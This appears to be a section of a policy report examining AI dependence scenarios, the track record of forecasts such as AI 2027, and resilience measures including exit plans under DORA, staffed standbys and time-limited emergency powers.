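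Only the Polish colonoscopy study and the Turkish school trial measured what people could do by themselves after using AI. Both found a decline, but the Turkish pupils whose AI gave hints instead of answers had no detectable loss. Neither study lasted long enough to support a projection of continuing decline.

Terziyan and colleagues dismiss opposing views as lacking empirical support, yet one of their own examples is a study in which interpreters' working memory improved after they trained with AI. They set it aside because it covers a niche skill and may not apply to other professions, but finding polyps is also a niche skill, and findings about it may not apply to other professions either. Elsewhere in the supplement they are more careful, and concede that the evidence doesn't prove that decline is inevitable and that only observation over many years can settle the matter.

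### The assumptions side by side

In the table below, an assumption is "measured" if researchers have collected relevant data, "argued" if the writer gives reasons for it, and "stipulated" if the writer takes it as given.

| Assumption | Kasirzadeh | Sahoo | Terziyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability keeps growing | Stipulated | Stipulated | Measured to date, argued beyond |
| Everyone adopts AI | Stipulated | Argued | Measured in part, argued beyond |
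| Nobody organises effective resistance | Stipulated | Argued | Not assumed, since people restrict AI in one future |
| Lost skills do not recover | Stipulated | Argued, then built into the equation | Argued from short studies |
| Institutions do not learn | Stipulated | Argued, with one budget case | Stipulated |

The measurements all concern what AI can do and how many organisations use it. But the claim that dependence becomes irreversible rests mainly on the last three assumptions, which are about how people and institutions respond, and the scenarios have little or no data on those. The existing evidence is mixed. For example, the Norwegian doctors who gave up their AI showed no significant lasting loss, while Hungary's government learned from each emergency how to make the next one easier to declare.

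A thought experiment can stipulate its assumptions, because its purpose is to find out what would follow from them. Stipulating them becomes a problem when somebody quotes the conclusion without the assumptions.

### What five assumptions do to a probability

Suppose a scenario needs all five assumptions, each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, so the truth of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. A reader who considers each assumption 80 per cent likely should therefore still expect the scenario not to happen. The combined chance is 59 per cent if each assumption is 90 per cent likely, and 8 per cent if each is 60 per cent likely.

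People tend to overestimate the likelihood of detailed scenarios because detail makes a story more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher odds, although a break in relations for any reason must be at least as likely as a break after an invasion. The two economic blocs and three blacked-out continents in Kasirzadeh's scenario may likewise make it seem more likely to readers.

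The assumptions in these scenarios are probably not independent. If AI becomes far more capable, more organisations will adopt it, and more people will lose practice as a result. If the first assumption has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each of the other four has a 95 per cent chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 65 per cent. That chance can't exceed 80 per cent, because all five can't be more likely to be true than the first alone.

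Correlation between assumptions can also lower their combined probability. If universal adoption eliminated 40 per cent of jobs, millions of people would have a reason to organise, so an absence of resistance would be less likely.

A society could also become unable to manage without AI by several routes, such as neglected budgets, lost skills or a badly handled emergency. If three independent routes each had a 33 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leading to that outcome would be about 70 per cent. But the routes probably share some assumptions. For example, all three might need AI to keep improving, and each might also need four separate assumptions of its own. If every assumption had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the combined chance would fall to about 64 per cent.

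The argument from conjunction therefore counts heavily against any one detailed scenario but much less against the general worry. Showing that Kasirzadeh's power-grid attack is unlikely does little to settle whether a society could drift into dependence some other way.

### How AI 2027 has fared

Most long-horizon scenarios make no claims that anyone can check yet. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is an exception because it begins with the near future. It describes, month by month and with numbers, how AI might automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027.

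In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, project members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimate that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, so a year of events in the story took about eighteen months in reality. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would be unreliable but many companies would still find uses for them.

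The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rises from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The leading American companies were within two months of one another, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

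The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by subject, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. It is also not entirely clear what the scenario predicted about the length of programming task that AI could complete. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace in the project's central model, but at 0.66 times the pace in a graph the project had published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, though they published the individual results and reported that their timelines had become longer during 2025.

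The scenario's progress from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 if it ran at 65 per cent of the original pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. They also planned to track company revenues and valuations through 2026, the year the scenario's leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion.

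Other short-range records are also mixed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to judge. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, nearly all made for a year ahead, and rates 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong.

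These records provide little evidence about 2049, partly because errors grow with the length of the forecast. If a scenario puts 23 years of progress between 2026 and 2049 and the world moves at 65 per cent of that pace, the same events arrive in about 2061. By then several new governments, and perhaps new technologies, will have changed the scenario's starting conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of political and economic predictions from experts over two decades and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead.

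The grading of *AI 2027* covers test scores, revenue and computing power. A good record on these would be evidence for the first assumption in the table, that AI capability keeps growing. Even a perfect record couldn't show how societies will respond, including whether workers will organise, whether agencies will go on training people or whether a country will recover from a blackout.

Some things can be projected decades ahead because much of what determines them has already happened. If a country stops training radiologists, the ages of its current radiologists largely determine how many will be left in 2049, however capable AI becomes. The only assumption about behaviour is that nobody restarts the training, which the health ministry can check every year.

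## Measures that keep dependence reversible and emergency powers limited

Most proposals for keeping dependence on AI reversible are mundane. Institutions would count the people and suppliers a service needs, keep some in reserve and practise using the reserve. For example, a health ministry that counts its radiologists every year can restart training while it still has radiologists to teach. Limiting emergency powers mostly means writing laws before an emergency. Little of this is technically difficult, but it costs money every year and helps only when something goes wrong.

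### Measuring dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) proposes indicators of how much influence people still have. The economic indicators include AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The cultural ones include how much widely consumed content people create and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. The political ones include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still follow it.

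Most of these indicators would be hard to measure today. National accounts don't separate AI from other capital, and a company and its auditor could honestly disagree about who made a decision that software recommended and a manager signed. The complexity of legislation is easier to measure, but tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, so complexity alone doesn't show AI's effect. Kulveit et al. also leave open how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

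*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) measures dependence on single tasks with a "dependency ratio," which divides the AI's performance alone by that of a person and the AI together. If the AI alone decides 90 per cent of benefit claims correctly, and a caseworker using it decides 95 per cent correctly, the ratio is about 0.95. The paper classes anything from 0.8 to 1 as dominated by AI. But the ratio would be the same whether the caseworker gets 88 per cent right by herself or 20 per cent, so it doesn't show whether the agency could manage without the software. A useful test of dependence has to include some work done without AI.

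An agency could report several more useful figures now:

- how many of its staff have recently done the job unaided, how old they are and how many people are in training
- how much of the normal workload it handled the last time it ran without AI
- which model and which data centres each of its services ultimately uses
- what share of decisions a person made from the original documents

AI companies could add information about how much their users rely on AI. *Who's in Charge?* applies a scale for reliance to real conversations with Claude. At the low end, users treat AI as one tool among many and function normally without it. Higher up, they have difficulty functioning without it and become distressed when it is unavailable. The scale reveals little about organisations, and outsiders can't check the results without access to the conversations. The companies' own dependence on AI also needs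 measuring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of where AI researchers from many countries agree, calls for basic figures on how far developers have automated their research, such as how they divide the effort between people and AI.

Collecting such figures would cost little compared with running the services. A more likely problem is that the figures look fine until it is too late. A manager could list caseworkers as trained even though none has decided a claim by hand for years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline so subtly that nobody notices before people have ceded their authority, and it suggests studies that follow the same systems over time. A simple version would be to repeat the same unaided test every year.

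### Exit plans and critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier failing or its service deteriorating, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The company must be able to leave without harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients, according to the extract from Unified Compliance. It must also identify alternatives and test its plans.

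If a bank uses an outside AI system to flag payments that look fraudulent, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the contract to let the bank leave if the supplier proves bad at managing risk or if the arrangement stops regulators from supervising the bank properly. The bank must also plan in advance who would check payments the day after it left and how it would get its data back.

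RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports the view of Copla, a compliance vendor, that most financial institutions think a termination clause and a notice period satisfy DORA's rules. Copla has an interest in worrying its customers, but it is right that a bank can have the legal right to end a service and still be unable to stop using it in practice.

DORA also helps supervisors see risks to the financial system that no single bank can see. Financial companies must keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors combined these registers to find out which suppliers matter most to the whole system and how hard each would be to replace (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, which they now oversee directly (Morgan Lewis' *DORA*, 2025).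 The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). It didn't include any specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though banks can use AI models through the cloud companies.

A similar law for hospitals and benefit agencies would be a good start, but copying DORA would leave gaps. A bank can comply by planning to move to another supplier, so it does not have to employ anyone who can do the work without AI. If both suppliers use the same model, moving will not protect the bank from a flaw in that model. Small organisations may also be unable to afford to connect, test and secure several suppliers' systems.

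Exit plans can also fail if everyone uses them at once. If three suppliers each serve a third of the banks and one collapses, the other two each need 50 per cent more capacity, possibly within hours. Rehearsals should therefore involve many organisations together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

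### When a standby is worth its cost

A standby is worth having if its yearly cost is lower than the harm it is expected to prevent in a year. That expected harm is the yearly chance of a failure multiplied by the chance that the standby works and by the harm it would then prevent. The break-even chance of failure is the yearly cost divided by the product of the last two numbers, and the standby is worth having if the actual chance is higher.

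The smaller benefits agency could have kept its thirty appeals officers. If each costs $80,000 a year, the total is $2.4 million a year. If the AI system had to stop, the officers could decide the most urgent claims and train new caseworkers, preventing $80 million of a possible $200 million in harm. Without practice, they may have only an even chance of succeeding. Suppose practising without the software for one morning a month raises that chance to 90 per cent. For the agency's 60 caseworkers, those mornings would take at most about $130,000 of working time a year.

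| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Expected saving per failure | Break-even chance of failure per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby certain to work | $2.4 million | $80 million | 3% |
| No rehearsals, even chance of working | $2.4 million | $40 million | 6% |
| Monthly rehearsals, 90% chance of working | $2.53 million | $72 million | 3.5% |
| Same, counting only $12 million of harm to the agency itself | $2.53 million | $10.8 million | 23% |

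The amounts are invented, but they show that the director can decide without a forecast for 2049. She has to judge whether a court order, a bankruptcy or a serious fault is likely to stop the system more often than about once in 28 years. Rehearsals are good value, since they cost about a twentieth as much as the staff and nearly halve the break-even chance.

The last row shows why sensible managers cut standbys that society would want to keep. Most of the harm falls on claimants, while the agency's budget records only overtime and contractors' fees. *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues that the benefits of resilience in general are so diffuse that each organisation has a reason to underinvest. Someone outside the agency, probably the finance ministry or a regulator, would have to require the standby or pay for it.

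The last people who can teach a job are worth keeping more for the recruits they can train than for the claims they could decide themselves. If each of the thirty officers taught two recruits for eighteen months, and all 90 of them then did the same, the agency would have 240 new caseworkers after three years, the number it was missing when the court ruled. Once the officers have left, the agency can't recover their knowledge by restoring their salaries to the budget.

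### Absorbing the harm

Some failures will happen anyway. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) consider what a society can do without changing which AI systems exist or who has them. They don't think restricting developers will be enough, because training becomes cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If the trend continues, governments would eventually have to police very small developers, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

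"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to damage into a use of AI, an initial harm and its wider impact, and looks for ways to intervene before each. In its simplest example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to secret files. The company can avoid the attack by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the files. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen files are less useful to whoever buys them.

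Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, in which nobody intends any harm. Avoidance could mean banning automation of some high-stakes decisions until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials before approving new drugs. Defence could include audits and protection for staff who report problems. One remedy would be for a government agency to remove a harmful AI system from its role, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations, without claiming that any would work.

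A ban on automating appeals would have kept the benefits agency's thirty officers in practice. Removing the AI system failed because nobody could take over its work. Removal works only if someone has already paid to keep a substitute ready.

The framework has attracted more money and research since 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, including technical work on AI resilience, and Anthropic has announced $10 million for research on AI's economic effects. Britain's AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million for projects that protect societal systems, which would fund the agency's standby for about two years. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

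*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure a society's resilience, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the approach to companies and AI agents. The first paper notes a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adapting, which may change it. A manual fallback is a way of coping, but it might be better to redesign some services so that they need neither the old staff nor one particular AI system, for example by replacing a complicated benefit test with a flat payment.

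There is still very little evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI risks. The examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* come from dangers that didn't involve AI, and the report warns that defensive tools can also help attackers. A program that finds software vulnerabilities for engineers to fix is just as useful to someone who wants to exploit them.

### Writing emergency powers in advance

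Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Drago and Laine expect better defences to make emergency rule less likely. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that catastrophes have historically created the conditions for governments to seize power, so people who value liberty should be the strongest supporters of technology that prevents catastrophes.

For crises, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend contingency powers that would start automatically when predefined conditions occurred. Within judicial limits, the government could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict how AI systems operate, and contact other governments through prearranged channels.

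South Africa's constitution shows how to make emergency powers end. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of members, and every later one needs 60 per cent. Courts can rule on whether the declaration, the extensions and anything the government does under them are valid. In the United States, by contrast, the president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress has to act to stop it. Both houses voted in 2019 to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they didn't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

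A law for AI crises could combine these ideas. Suppose attackers have tampered with a model that banks and pharmacies use. An independent technical body certifies the danger and publishes its reasons. The government may then restrict that model and inspect its supplier's records for 21 days, but it gains no powers over elections, courts, journalists or protests. Each extension needs the legislature's approval, by a larger majority each time. A judge can examine the secret evidence and cancel the order.

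This law's trigger is useless if the government doesn't know it has occurred. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI sent an email, so companies would need a legal duty to report. Automatic activation makes it harder for a leader to invent an emergency, but it could also activate emergency powers when ordinary ones would be enough. A trigger that only permits the government to act may be safer.

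Narrow powers might not fit an unforeseen crisis, and the government could then use its general emergency law, which has all the powers the AI law left out. The AI law would have to rule this out explicitly, and a frightened legislature could still repeal it. Requiring a supermajority doesn't help if one party already has one. El Salvador's governing party won 54 of 60 seats in 2024, so even an 80 per cent rule would not have ended the country's state of exception. Judges may also hesitate to overrule a government on a technical question during a crisis.

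The 21 days are realistic only if banks and pharmacies can manage that long without the model. Similarly, the "kill switches" that Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to build will help only if users can cope with a shutdown. Money spent on fallbacks therefore also helps limit how long emergency powers last.

Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have formal duties in a crisis, in addition to research and advice. The institutes have the expertise and already work with the leading companies, but they would need more money and a clear position among competing agencies. The recommendation would also place their staff close to the centres of political power. This would speed up decisions, but an institute might find it hard to refuse a prime minister. That makes it a poor choice to certify that the trigger for emergency powers has been met, which a separate body could do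 instead.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose drafting treaties before a crisis. This has a precedent in the agreement on hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigeration that warm the climate. An American-led draft to phase them down existed years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Drafting takes few resources, and it lets governments discuss the wording before anyone is to blame for a disaster. But the plan postpones the most contentious questions, including enforcement, who pays and how much sovereignty countries give up, and disputes over these could still prevent an agreement.

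### Is resilience enough, and can one country do it alone?

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience than restrict AI companies. Bernardi and colleagues want both, and recommend that companies release powerful systems in stages to give society time to adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that companies' use of AI to develop more AI might one day speed up progress beyond what societies can manage, and calls for research into how plausible this is and how soon it could happen.

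Slowing AI development would do more to protect against attacks than to prevent the loss of skill. A new method of attack may appear within months, while hospitals take years to replace old software, so a slower pace would give defenders more time to catch up. It would do much less for the benefits agency, whose appeals officers would have left even if AI had stopped improving. Only keeping staff and having them practise regularly can prevent that loss of skill.

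Competition is a more serious objection to acting alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors. Kulveit and his co-authors expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost to a limit, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may eventually be those whose people have the least influence.

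This argument is persuasive for armed forces and for companies that sell abroad, but much less so for public services. A benefits agency that spends $2.5 million a year on a standby won't lose claimants to a foreign rival. A large market can also impose conditions on foreign companies. Under DORA, Amazon, Google and Microsoft accept European oversight to keep their European customers. One country can therefore do a lot to keep its own services' dependence on AI reversible, though it can't stop the rest of the world from becoming dependent.

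Kulveit and his co-authors admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment." They say that nobody has even described convincingly how very capable AI could become part of society while people kept real influence over it. Exit plans and standbys don't solve this problem, because a country could keep thirty trained officers in every agency and still have millions of citizens whose work nobody needs. These measures give people a way to replace the AI systems, but Sienicki and Sienicki also count effective decision rights and institutions that can revise the arrangement among the safeguards against permanent disempowerment, and those depend on politics.

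A complete plan may not be necessary. Bernardi and colleagues point out that Britain greatly reduced smoking and pedestrian deaths over time through many separate measures. But Britain took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood, and AI, unlike cigarettes or cars, could replace the officials trying to regulate it.
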